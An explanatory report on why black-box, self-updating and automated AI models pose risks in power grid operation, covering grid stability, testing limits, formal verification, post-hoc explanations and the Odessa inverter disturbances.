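# Black-box AI models, dynamic updating and automation as risk factors in safety-critical infrastructure

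## How a power grid is kept running and where AI models enter

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as electricity, water and transport networks, whose failure would endanger lives or halt much of an economy. Its operators are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. Three properties of an AI system can each increase risk. The model may be a black box, meaning that experts can't tell how it arrives at its outputs. It may be dynamically updated, meaning that it changes after deployment without anyone validating the change. The system may also be automated, meaning that the model's outputs control equipment without anyone approving them.

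The grouping comes from *AI systems in the energy sector*, a June 2026 article by Heymann, Huang and colleagues in the *International Journal of Electrical Power and Energy Systems*. Its five authors work at two Swiss research institutions, the French transmission operator RTE and the Electric Power Research Institute. The article is about electricity transmission, and the power grid makes a good main example. It behaves like a single machine spread over a country or a continent, so a wrong action in one place can have effects hundreds of kilometres away within seconds.

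### What has to hold for the lights to stay on

A grid connects power stations, wind and solar farms and batteries to consumers. The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. The sign of a mismatch is the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Large conventional generators are heavy rotors that all turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency. When consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the motion of the rotors. They slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. At the first instant it falls at this rate:

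rate of fall (Hz per second) = nominal frequency × power shortfall ÷ (2 × kinetic energy stored in the rotors)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 150 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy in its spinning machines and loses a power station producing 1.5 gigawatts. The frequency starts to fall by 50 × 1.5 ÷ 300, or 0.25 Hz per second. Without any corrective response, it would take about five seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, the level at which automatic switches in Britain begin cutting off customers to save the rest of the system. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, which are electronic converters that produce alternating current. They add little or no kinetic energy unless their controls imitate it, so the frequency changes faster as they replace spinning generators.

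Voltage must also stay within limits, typically five or ten per cent of the design value. Unlike frequency, it differs from place to place. If it sags too far, motors stall and the sag can deepen into a collapse. If it climbs too high, it damages equipment, and generators disconnect to protect themselves. Operators control voltage mostly through reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields and delivers no net energy.

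The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major element, such as a line, a transformer or a large generator. The rule is expensive because it leaves capacity unused. Two identical parallel lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts could together carry 2,000, but the operator may load them with only about 1,000 in total, because if one fails the other immediately takes the whole flow. After a real loss, one more failure may push the grid outside its limits, so operators have a limited time, commonly around half an hour, to rearrange flows so that the grid meets the rule again.

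Software continually checks the rule by calculating the flows and voltages that would follow each of a list of possible losses. These calculations show where the grid would settle, but not whether it would survive the swings on the way there. Operators check that with dynamic security assessment, which simulates a list of possible faults to see whether the grid would stay stable after each one. One standard result is the critical clearing time, the longest that a short circuit can last before nearby generators fall out of step with the rest. The simulations require a lot of computation, which limits how many cases an operator can study while conditions are changing.

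### Who or what acts, from milliseconds to years

Protection relays are among the fastest layers. A relay measures current and voltage at one point and trips a circuit breaker when the readings cross settings that engineers calculated in advance. On a transmission line, the whole sequence commonly takes about a tenth of a second or less. Inverter controls are at least as fast.

Over the following seconds, automatic frequency control takes over. Governors, which regulate turbine speed, open the steam or water valves further as frequency drops, and batteries discharge. Both respond roughly in proportion to the deviation. A slower central program then sends revised output targets every few seconds until the frequency returns to its nominal value.

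Control-room operators work on a timescale of minutes, calling on reserves, dealing with alarms, and opening or closing substation breakers to reroute power, known as switching or topology control. Software already does much of the routine dispatch. In Texas, an optimisation program calculates about every five minutes how much each plant should produce to minimise cost without overloading a line, and the results go to the plants without an operator approving each one. In Britain, the control room of the National Energy System Operator (NESO) instructs generators and other providers to raise or lower their output. The number of these instructions rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). NESO staff also schedule, four hours to a day ahead, which units will run. The registration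 paper for NESO's *Volta* scheduling project describes this work as a heavily manual, 47-step analysis.

Planners have days to years to make decisions. They choose when a line can come out of service for maintenance, study requests to connect new plants, and decide where to build.

Much of the grid already runs without human approval, and has for decades. Relays, governors and dispatch programs are ordinary automation that follows settings and equations engineers wrote and can read. Human review, in which a person checks and approves an output before it takes effect, is possible only when there is enough time. Nobody can review a decision that must be made within a tenth of a second, but a control-room operator may have a few minutes and a planner several weeks.

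### Which AI uses are in service

Grid operators use AI models mostly for slower tasks, and mostly for forecasting. One example is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (August 2025) describes two machine-learning tools that ERCOT had developed for real-time use. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts demand from large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can cut their use at short notice. Both produce new forecasts every hour, for the next two hours in five-minute steps and for the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of seven models, most of them built from decision trees (chains of if-then questions). A deep neural network, which turns inputs into an output through many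 layers of weighted sums, provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff consult the tools on an internal web platform when they investigate market problems.

ERCOT was still developing a third tool, for detecting erroneous market prices. It is meant to replace a rule-based check that is slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months, so readable rules don't guarantee that someone will find a fault. Frequency and voltage control appear in the white paper only in a list of possible industry uses of machine learning. ERCOT's preliminary list of ideas for its own use includes a faster way to calculate secure power flows. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because the models are hard to interpret and explain.

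In Britain, the grid control room uses a machine-learning forecast called Quartz Solar. It combines satellite images with weather data to predict solar output up to days ahead and refines the forecast minute by minute. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* describes the tool as fully integrated into NESO's operations. Open Climate Fix, which developed the tool, also claims that it is 2.8 times as accurate as earlier methods. However, NESO (2025) noted that staff still revised the half-hourly forecasts of national demand by hand during the day. Volta, NESO's programme for AI in the control room, has funded a real-time demand predictor and a tool that advises on the 47-step scheduling job, both as innovation projects due to end in February 2026. Volta's larger aim is a new dispatch system, which NESO was still developing when Woodhouse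 (2026) presented it to energy regulators in April.

Planning offices use language models as well. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, has a tool called HyperQ that reads applications to connect new plants and flags gaps, such as incomplete proof that the developer controls the site. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. An error here wastes time and money, but people have weeks to find it.

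Uses of AI closer to real time are experimental. Dynamic security assessment is an obvious candidate, because a trained model can instantly give an estimate that a simulation takes much longer to compute. The model can classify a grid state as safe or unsafe, or predict a number such as the critical clearing time. Tuohy (2025), in *AI for transmission operations and planning*, presented a neural network from the Electric Power Research Institute that learned from simulated disturbances to predict the stability of voltage, frequency and generator angles from live grid measurements. Of the six applications in their set, Heymann and colleagues class AI-based security assessment and autonomous switching as futuristic. In autonomous switching, a model would reconfigure the grid in five-minute steps without human intervention. They expect assistants that advise operators on switching much sooner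 than full autonomy. AI control of inverters is no further along, and ERCOT's catalogue lists real-time control of small distributed resources only as a possible use.

Newer statements from operators are consistent with this. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," PJM's chief strategy officer wrote in October 2026, adding that operator discretion mattered more than ever (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, written for the British government, Yu (2026) drew on about 80 survey responses and more than 40 expert interviews. Yu described the use of AI across the energy system as "partial rather than systemic" and found that autonomous grid functions were neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world. Tools "to control and operate the grid" were among the most prominent current uses in the survey, but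 that category is broad enough to include forecasts and advice to operators, and Yu does not say how many of the tools act on their own.

The most likely exception is on the consumers' side of the meter. The UK government reports that companies already use AI to manage electric vehicle charging, which involves far too many small commands for a person to approve one by one. Each command is trivial, but together they move enough power to affect the grid.

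Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, wrote in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) that AI had gone from early pilots to increasing operational use in a year. In the US, the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools that support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (2026) reports that uneven AI output and output that nobody can audit are holding utilities back.

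### Deciding whether a system has one of the three properties

"Black box" and "automation" are loose words in ordinary use. Heymann and colleagues tie each property to a yes-or-no rule, because they use the answers, with four others, to rank AI systems by risk. A model is a black box if it relies on algorithms that experts in the field cannot interpret and the available explanations do not reveal its decision logic. A system has dynamic updates if it learns online (training continues in service, and new data keep altering the model), retrains automatically or otherwise adjusts its own parameters after deployment. It has automation if it starts or carries out operational actions by itself. The annex to their article gives examples on both sides of each line:

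| Property | Clear yes | Yes, but close | No, but close | Clear no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | Deep neural network that predicts the risk of cascading failure | Deep neural network with post-hoc explanations only | Gradient boosting with clear feature importance | Linear regression that forecasts demand |
| Dynamic update | Demand forecaster that updates continuously from new data | Continuous online learning from operational events | Monthly retraining with human approval | Yearly retraining by engineers |
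| Automation | Real-time adjustment of inverters' reactive power | Autonomous balancing of the system | Recommendation that needs an operator's confirmation | Dashboard that suggests switching actions |

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method computes afterwards. For example, it might attribute a high demand forecast mainly to temperature. Because this account may not match how the model actually produced the output, a deep network with only post-hoc explanations is still a black box.

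Gradient boosting is a more debatable case. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, often hundreds, and a feature-importance score ranks the inputs by how much they contribute. The ranking shows which inputs matter but not how the model combines them in a given case. ERCOT lists the same scores among its techniques for explaining models that are otherwise hard to interpret. Under the annex, most of the models in ERCOT's battery forecast would not count as black boxes but its extreme-weather network would, though an engineer might struggle to trace the cause of a bad forecast in either.

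A model passes the test for dynamic updates if engineers approve each update, however often updates happen. A model that engineers retrain and approve every month passes, while one that retrains itself once a year would fail. Issuing a new forecast every hour is not in itself a dynamic update, since new inputs can run through an unchanged model.

Under the rule in Heymann and colleagues' annex, a tool is automated if it can start an operational action without a person's approval. They do not quite follow this rule themselves. They class a European demand-forecasting tool as automated because its output may flow automatically into other studies, and a Swiss tool that estimates electricity savings because it runs without oversight, but neither starts an operational action. The annex rule is stricter and is the better one to keep, because it distinguishes tools that only supply figures for reports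 from tools that can operate a breaker.

### From a fault in a model to a blackout

A model harms a grid only if it has a fault that escapes detection, takes effect and then spreads. For example, a neural network might classify grid states as safe or unsafe. Its training data contains few windy nights with hardly any rotating generators running, and it wrongly labels some of those nights safe. The engineers' test cases come from the same data, so the network passes. On one of those nights, the control room relies on the label and lets flows rise on a long line. Then lightning strikes, a relay correctly disconnects the line, and generators that a proper simulation would have shown to be at risk fall out of step and disconnect too.

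A black-box model weakens the defence at the second step. Engineers who cannot read the model's logic have to find faults by testing, and tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. Ofgem's guidance goes further and treats AI systems in general as impossible to test fully or explain completely.

Dynamic updates affect the first step because they can introduce a fault into a model that had none when engineers accepted it. They also undermine the second, because the test results are for a version that is no longer running. Freezing the model only partly solves the first problem, because the model is still open to drift, a growing mismatch between the conditions it was trained on and those it now meets, as when a region adds thousands of batteries.

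Automation removes the defence at the third step, which is human review. An operator who knows that the grid is delicate on windy nights might question the "safe" label, but an automated system acts on the model's output as soon as it is produced.

Whether the damage then spreads depends largely on the model's task and the grid's own defences. Heymann and colleagues treat how far a failure reaches as a separate question, since a failure in a model that coordinates transmission switching affects the region, unlike one in a model that runs the heating in a single building. The N-1 rule is meant to stop the spread, but it guarantees only that the grid will survive one loss at a time. If the same faulty model controls thousands of inverters or car chargers, they may all make the same wrong move in the same second, and a grid with enough margin to lose its largest power station may not have enough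 to withstand that.

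## Why faults in black-box models escape inspection and testing

A neural network can label some dangerous windy nights as safe and still pass every test its engineers run. Tracing one such network from its training data to its output helps show why.

### From training data to a verdict

Engineers generate thousands of grid states, each a list of numbers such as the demand at every substation and the output of every generator. They run the simulations of dynamic security assessment on each state and label it "safe" if the grid stays stable after every fault on the assessment's list, or "unsafe" if it doesn't. The network starts with random weights. A training program feeds it the states in batches, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and measure accuracy on states not used in training.

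To reach a verdict, the network passes the numbers through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The last layer combines the neurons into a single score. Above some threshold, the verdict is "safe".

An engineer can print every weight in the model and repeat the arithmetic by hand, but won't find a statement about grids. The engineer can check a relay setting such as "trip above 2,000 amps" against the rating of the line. There is no comparable reference for a weight of 0.37 between two neurons, and its effect depends on which other neurons are above zero at that moment.

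Even small neural networks are too complex for a person to check by reading them. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) used networks with three layers of 50 neurons. For a test grid of 118 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect), such a network has about 11,000 weights, or about 2,200 after 80% of them are forced to zero. While a given set of neurons is on and the rest are off, the network is a linear formula that anyone could read. But 150 neurons can be on or off in about 10⁴⁵ combinations, each with its own formula. Most never occur, but enough do that nobody can check them one at a time. Finding out what a single neuron responds to is useful, but it doesn't produce a rule that covers all the cases.

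### How much a faultless test proves

Engineers who can't check the rule have to check the results. Suppose the network gives a wrong verdict with unknown probability p on each case, and the test cases are independent draws from the conditions it will meet in service. The chance of getting through n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A faultless test rules out, with 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest p left standing satisfies

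(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

According to the rule of three, a thousand faultless trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 faultless trials.

A model that checks 500 possible faults every five minutes produces about 53 million results a year, so even at one error per 100,000 it would make around 500 errors. If the model makes a single error during the test, the number of cases needed to demonstrate that rate rises to about 474,000. If the engineers retrain the network to remove the error, they have to start the count again.

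Making the test cases representative is much harder than finding the computing time to run them. At ten seconds per simulation, 300,000 cases take 35 days on one processor and less than a day on fifty. But if one grid state in 1,000 is dangerous, 300,000 typical states include only about 300 dangerous ones, and getting all 300 right shows only that the network misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous states. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 dangerous states, or 30 million typical ones. Engineers can simulate extra dangerous states, but only if they know which conditions produce them. If they had known that windy nights with few rotating generators were a problem, they would have put more of them in the training data.

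Waiting for real operation to supply the cases doesn't work well either. Three years of five-minute readings contain just over 300,000 grid states, but consecutive states are nearly the same, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. Those years may also include only a handful of severe storms.

*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses such a test. Its method draws sample grid conditions that meet a learned criterion for stability and calculates whether the grid really is stable in each. If no sample is unstable, the criterion passes. Otherwise, the method adds the unstable samples and new samples from around them to the training data and repeats the process. The paper calls a criterion that also passes a much larger final test "almost certainly valid". By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 accepted conditions could still be unstable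 after 10,000 faultless samples. This bound holds only if the final samples played no part in earlier rounds and resemble the conditions the grid will meet.

In the undated preprint review *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie finds that research on AI in power systems still relies heavily on offline accuracy and a limited set of simulated scenarios. Changes in grid layout, failed sensors and rare combinations of faults get too little attention. An accuracy score also weights all errors equally, although a false alarm costs some money and a missed instability may cause a blackout.

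### Average error and worst-case error

The best measurements of what tests miss come from a related task, optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without violating any limit on generators or lines. Solving this problem thousands of times is slow, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer. Because the limits are explicit equations, anyone can calculate how far a prediction violates them.

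Venzke and colleagues worked out how to find the worst prediction a network could make. They gave each neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. This turns the network into a set of linear constraints, and an optimisation program can then search a range of inputs for the one that causes the largest violation. If the search runs to completion, no other input in the range can cause a larger one. They let each load vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

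The networks' mean error in generator output was below 1% on all seven test grids, which had 9 to 300 buses. The table compares the largest violations among the 100,000 training and test samples with the proven worst case. Values are in megawatts, averaged over five networks per grid.

| Test grid | Generator limits: worst in data | Generator limits: proven worst | Line limits: worst in data | Line limits: proven worst |
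|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

For the 118-bus grid, the network could overload a line by 511 megawatts, 32.7 times the 16 megawatts that the data alone would suggest. The generator violation of 998 megawatts is almost a quarter of that grid's maximum demand. The 57-bus result proves that no input in the range leads to an overloaded line, which no test could prove.

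The worst inputs lay at the edges of the range, and random samples seldom land there. If the 300-bus grid's 199 loads were all the same size, total demand in 95% of the samples would fall between about 78% and 82% of the maximum, because high demand in some places would offset low demand in others. But a cold evening raises real demand nearly everywhere at once, so 100,000 random samples might not include any state that resembles a winter peak. Venzke and colleagues also left out demand above 100%, because the problem then often has no solution without cutting off customers. This was reasonable for their study, but operators most need a correct answer when demand is that high.

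They also found that training a network on a wider range than it will serve partly remedies the problem. On three of the grids, trimming eight percentage points from each end of the range cut all the worst-case figures to less than a fifth of their original size.

More recent work has found the same pattern on other problems. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, report that neural networks whose dispatch solutions cost on average less than 1% more than the minimum can, in the worst case, produce solutions that cost more than twice the minimum. These errors raise costs rather than breach safety limits, but the average does not reveal them either.

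Klamkin and colleagues also think that screening networks by their worst case "leads to overly pessimistic conclusions". They have a point, because a search that lets 199 loads vary independently may settle on a combination of demands that would never occur on a real grid. The largest error in the data is a lower limit on the true worst error, and the proven worst case is an upper limit. When the upper limit is 30 times the lower one, an engineer knows little about how large the error could be. Restricting the search to plausible combinations of demand would narrow the gap, but someone would have to decide which combinations are plausible, which is the same judgement that went wrong with the windy nights.

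### Small input changes that flip a verdict

A model can classify one grid state as stable and an almost identical one as unstable. This can be correct, because the two states may lie on either side of the grid's actual stability limit. It is a fault if both states are actually stable or both are unstable.

Random noise is a poor way to look for these flips because random errors mostly cancel. If a score depends equally on 100 measurements and each is off by 1%, random errors typically have a combined effect about 10 times that of a single error, compared with 100 times if they all push the score in the same direction. A network's output can therefore withstand years of ordinary measurement noise and still flip when tiny changes to many inputs all push it the same way.

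Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that changes of no more than 5% in demand and renewable output could lead a learned voltage controller to push the grid outside its safe range (*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*). They chose the changes as an attacker would, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not how often they would happen by accident.

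Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, developed a way to prove that a network classifying grid security will not flip its classification within a given distance of a given grid state. Researchers have since studied how to find such flips in stability-assessment models and how to defend against them, and *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) cites several of these studies. But such a proof shows only that the network's classifications are consistent, not that they are correct. A network that labels every windy night and all nearby grid states safe would pass even if some of those states were unsafe.

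### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification seems a natural remedy for the weakness of testing because it replaces sampling with mathematical proof. An engineer states a property that links a condition on the inputs to a condition on the outputs, such as "if every load is between 60% and 100% of its maximum, no line carries more than its rating." Software then tries to prove that the property holds for every input that meets the input condition.

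*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) describes two main strategies. The exhaustive search that Venzke and colleagues used gives an exact answer but becomes slow as networks grow. The other strategy calculates an upper limit on the worst case, layer by layer. It is much faster, but the limit can be far too high because the method doesn't fully account for how neurons' outputs vary together. For example, if one neuron outputs x and another outputs 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, their sum is always 1, but a method that tracks each range separately can only show that the sum is between 0 and 2. A limit within the line's rating proves the property, but a higher one may mean that the network is unsafe or only that the calculation is too loose.

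Researchers can now handle larger problems. In 2020, the exact search for limit violations took a few minutes on a laptop for networks of 150 neurons and grids of up to 300 buses. Calculating how far a prediction could be from the best solution was harder, and for the grids of 162 and 300 buses it was still unfinished after three hours. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, calculated a proven ceiling on how badly a network could break each operating limit, for grids of 57 to 793 buses. This does not prove that the network never breaks a limit. They used the full equations, including voltage and reactive power, which the earlier work had simplified away. They also built the fast layer-by-layer calculation into the training, so that the network learned to reduce its worst violations as well as its average error. This made the ceilings substantially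 lower than with ordinary training.

Engineers who want stronger proofs about a network may have to accept a less convenient model. Giraud and colleagues compared two kinds. The first predicts generator settings and leaves a conventional program to work out the resulting voltages and flows. This fits how operators control a grid, but the fast calculation used for proofs can't follow the conventional program's repeated trial and correction. The second predicts the voltage at every bus directly, so the software can check a line using only the four numbers that describe the voltages at its two ends. However, this network has many more outputs and takes longer to train, and its voltages may imply a slightly different demand from the real one. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the grid.

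In 2026 researchers also extended the methods to graph neural networks, which take the layout of the grid as an input and are used to approximate power flow and cascading failures. The toolbox presented in *NNV3* (2026) can calculate the range of outputs such a network could produce when data about both buses and lines are uncertain. The toolbox offers probabilistic guarantees for some very large networks outside the power sector, which label every pixel of a medical image, because exact verification of these networks is not yet feasible.

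So proofs are now possible for networks and grids of a useful size, though 793 buses is still far fewer than the 9,241 in the model of the European transmission system that Klamkin and colleagues used in their experiments. Deciding what to prove is a more stubborn problem. Limits on voltages and flows are short equations, but a proof for the safe-or-unsafe classifier must show that whenever the verdict is safe, the grid stays stable after every fault on the list. This is a much larger problem because the proof must cover the grid's motion over the seconds after each fault, for every starting state in the range. Any proof also depends on how accurately its equations describe the equipment.

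*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) argues that yes-or-no proofs also lose information because they treat marginal and severe breaches alike. A power line can usually tolerate running 1% over its rating for a minute, but at 50% over it may disconnect and start a cascade of failures.

Klamkin and colleagues check each answer as it comes, rather than proving anything about the network in advance. One network proposes a dispatch, and a second proposes a solution to the dual, a mirror-image problem whose value can never exceed the lowest possible cost. If the dispatch's cost and the dual value are within 1% of each other, the dispatch must be within 1% of the best, and the system uses it. Otherwise a conventional solver takes over. On the European grid model, this method was up to 925 times as fast as the conventional solver alone.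 The design is attractive because nobody needs to understand either network. However, it requires a fast and certain way to check an answer, and for dynamic stability the obvious check is the slow simulation that the network was supposed to replace.

### What post-hoc explanations leave out

Developers more often respond to the black-box problem with post-hoc explanations. One popular method, LIME, makes many small random changes to a single input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Another, SHAP, is based on game theory. It adds the input features one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

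Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of instability on a typical night. Strong wind alone raises the estimate to 30%, a shortage of rotating generators alone leaves it at 10%, and both together raise it to 70%. Under the second method, adding wind first attributes 20 points to wind and 40 to the shortage. Adding the shortage first attributes no points to the shortage and 60 to wind. The method averages the two results, which gives 40 points to wind and 20 to the shortage. These averages don't show that the shortage raises the estimate only when the wind is strong.

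A different network might simply add 40 points for wind and 20 for the shortage. On the same night, it would produce the same risk estimate and the same explanation. But if the operator started more rotating generators, the first network's estimate would drop to 30% and the second's only to 50%. The explanation is correct by its own definition for both networks, but nobody could use it to predict how either estimate would change.

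Some explanations of a model's output have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper on image recognition, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Several methods that highlight the "important" pixels produced nearly the same picture as before, so the picture could not have reflected what the network had learned. Other methods, including some of the simplest, passed the test. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, published in 2020, Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real people's records but not on the artificial records that these two explanation methods generate, and the explanations pointed to harmless features. Deliberate deception of this kind is unlikely in a control room, but a similar problem could arise by accident. Changing one measurement at a time creates grid states that violate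 the laws of physics, such as a line flow that doesn't match the generation feeding it, so the explanation partly describes how the model behaves in states that cannot occur.

These methods are still worth running during development. If a stability verdict turns out to depend heavily on the day of the month, something is wrong, and an explanation is a cheap way to notice. A plausible explanation is much weaker evidence, since it is compatible with a faulty model. (Whether explanations help operators in the control room is a separate question.)

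### Models that engineers can read

Developers can also avoid black boxes by using models that people can read in full, such as a linear formula, a short decision tree or an additive model, which sums one curve per input. In the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, especially for data organised into meaningful measurements, and that developers should use a readable model wherever one performs as well.

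In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been deadly. The rule would have improved the model's score on held-out records. People caught it because they could read it, and they decided against using the more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues applied an additive model that included interactions between pairs of inputs to the same problem. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and it showed the asthma effect as a curve that a doctor could correct.

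How well this carries over to the grid depends on the task. Demand follows temperature, time of day and a few other familiar inputs, so a readable model may lose very little accuracy. Stability is harder to model readably because the real limit is a curved surface that depends on many measurements together, whereas a decision tree splits one measurement at a time, dividing the possible grid states into boxes. A tree that follows the curve closely needs so many branches that nobody can read it. A short tree can be made cautious by labelling every doubtful state unsafe, but the operator then runs some lines below what they could safely carry. That lost capacity is measurable, and a developer who proposes a black box for this task should be able to state it.

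### The precedent of inverter models

Grid engineers have already faced a version of this problem without any AI. The software inside solar inverters is ordinary code written by people, but the manufacturers treat it as proprietary. Plant owners give grid planners simplified models of the inverters to work with.

On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit. A circuit breaker cleared it within a twentieth of a second. The station lost 192 megawatts. Solar plants up to 200 miles away then cut their output by another 1,112 megawatts, although the short circuit had not disconnected any of them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, and its Texas counterpart, Texas RE, reported their investigation in *Odessa Disturbance* (2021).

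The largest share, 389 megawatts, came from inverters that shut down when the timing of the grid's voltage wave jumped. Another 269 megawatts came from inverters that reacted to voltage spikes lasting a few thousandths of a second. The standard simulations that planners use can't represent most of these causes, but more detailed simulations can. ERCOT had detailed models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants, but these appeared to lack the relevant thresholds and hard-coded responses, and ERCOT's own quality tests of the models had not shown the tripping. The plants also had paperwork to prove that their protection settings met the standard, and auditors checked this paperwork but not how the plants performed.

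On 4 June 2022, another fault near Odessa triggered a loss of 2,555 megawatts, including 1,711 from solar plants, according to NERC's report on the event. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) puts the total unexpected loss in major events since 2016 at more than 15,000 megawatts. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them in its own studies afterwards. For 150 plants, NERC (2025) also compared the settings that owners reported from the field with those in the models. In 87% of cases, the grid-wide model correctly recorded whether a plant responds to frequency changes, but it was correct in only 30% for one setting that governs how strongly the plant responds. CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) confirms that widespread losses of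 this kind continue.

The comparison with neural networks is imperfect, partly because the inverter manufacturers could read their own code. One of them identified the function behind the 389 megawatts, said that other protections made it unnecessary, and began shipping inverters with it disabled. The developer of a neural network has no equivalent function to find and switch off. However, a grid operator who owns a neural network has the complete model and can run it as often as necessary, which planners could not do with the inverters.

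The inverter problem also affects AI directly, because a network that classifies grid states is trained on labels from simulations that contain these same inverter models. If an inverter model leaves out a trip setting, the training and test labels are wrong in the same way, and the network can score 100% on the test while misclassifying states of the real grid. Neither the rule of three nor a formal proof protects against this, because both depend on the simulator being correct.

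### Whether a good record is enough

Some people think that the demand for interpretability is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. By the same reasoning, an accurate black box is better than a readable model that makes more mistakes. Readability does not guarantee that faults will be found either, since the people who wrote the code in the Odessa inverters could read it.

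This argument is strong where results come in quickly and errors do little harm. A solar forecast can be checked against actual output every half hour, which gives more than 17,000 comparisons in a year, in all kinds of weather. A bad day usually means some extra expense and some use of reserve power. If an opaque model has a better forecasting record than an interpretable one, there is little reason to reject it.

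Doctors who trusted aspirin could see whether their patients recovered, but a model's verdicts on grid stability don't build up a comparable record. The verdict "safe if this line fails" is tested only if the line fails, and most lines don't fail on most days, so a model could give dangerous verdicts for years without visible consequences. Operators should compare a sample of its verdicts with full simulations every day. This would help a good deal, but it measures agreement with the simulator, not with the grid. For rare and severe failures, there is mostly no track record that could replace understanding. Operators are therefore better off with a readable model, a proof about explicit limits or an independent check on every answer, and should keep the black box for suggesting which cases to simulate first.

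Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), most of whom work at Siemens, take a compatible view in *AI Hazard Management*, using a power-grid application as their example. They write that an AI system is hard to evaluate directly in operation because it derives its behaviour from large amounts of data. They propose that developers look at every stage for root causes, such as biased training data or an unclear definition of the operating conditions, and document the evidence that each one is under control. Auditors can review this evidence even when they can't interpret the model itself, though it covers only the causes on the list.

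### Diagnosis after a failure

Opacity slows investigations after something has gone wrong. After the first Odessa disturbance, only one plant could provide high-speed recordings from individual inverters that had tripped. Many inverters don't save such recordings for "minor" faults unless the owner changes a default setting. The investigators never found the cause of 51 megawatts of the loss. Most plant owners had not noticed any abnormal behaviour until someone asked, and several replied that their plant had "operated as designed".

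For a neural network, the equivalent of those recordings is a log of the exact inputs, the model version and the output. If the operator has kept one, an engineer can reproduce the wrong output in seconds, which NERC could not do with the inverters. Explaining the error takes much longer. The training data may have contained too few similar states, the simulator may have supplied wrong labels, a sensor may have been faulty, or the network may have learned a pattern that held only in the training data. The engineer can't tell these causes apart by inspecting the weights, and has to run new simulations or retrain the network on altered data to see whether the error goes away. Meanwhile, the operator has to decide whether to keep using the model without knowing how many other states it gets wrong.

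Removing the visible cause of a failure may not prevent another. In May 2021, inverters at a Texas solar plant tripped during a disturbance because the timing of the voltage wave jumped. The plant was updating them between that disturbance and a smaller one on 26 June. In June they tripped again because of excess current, and the investigators began to doubt whether disabling the first trip function would solve the problem.

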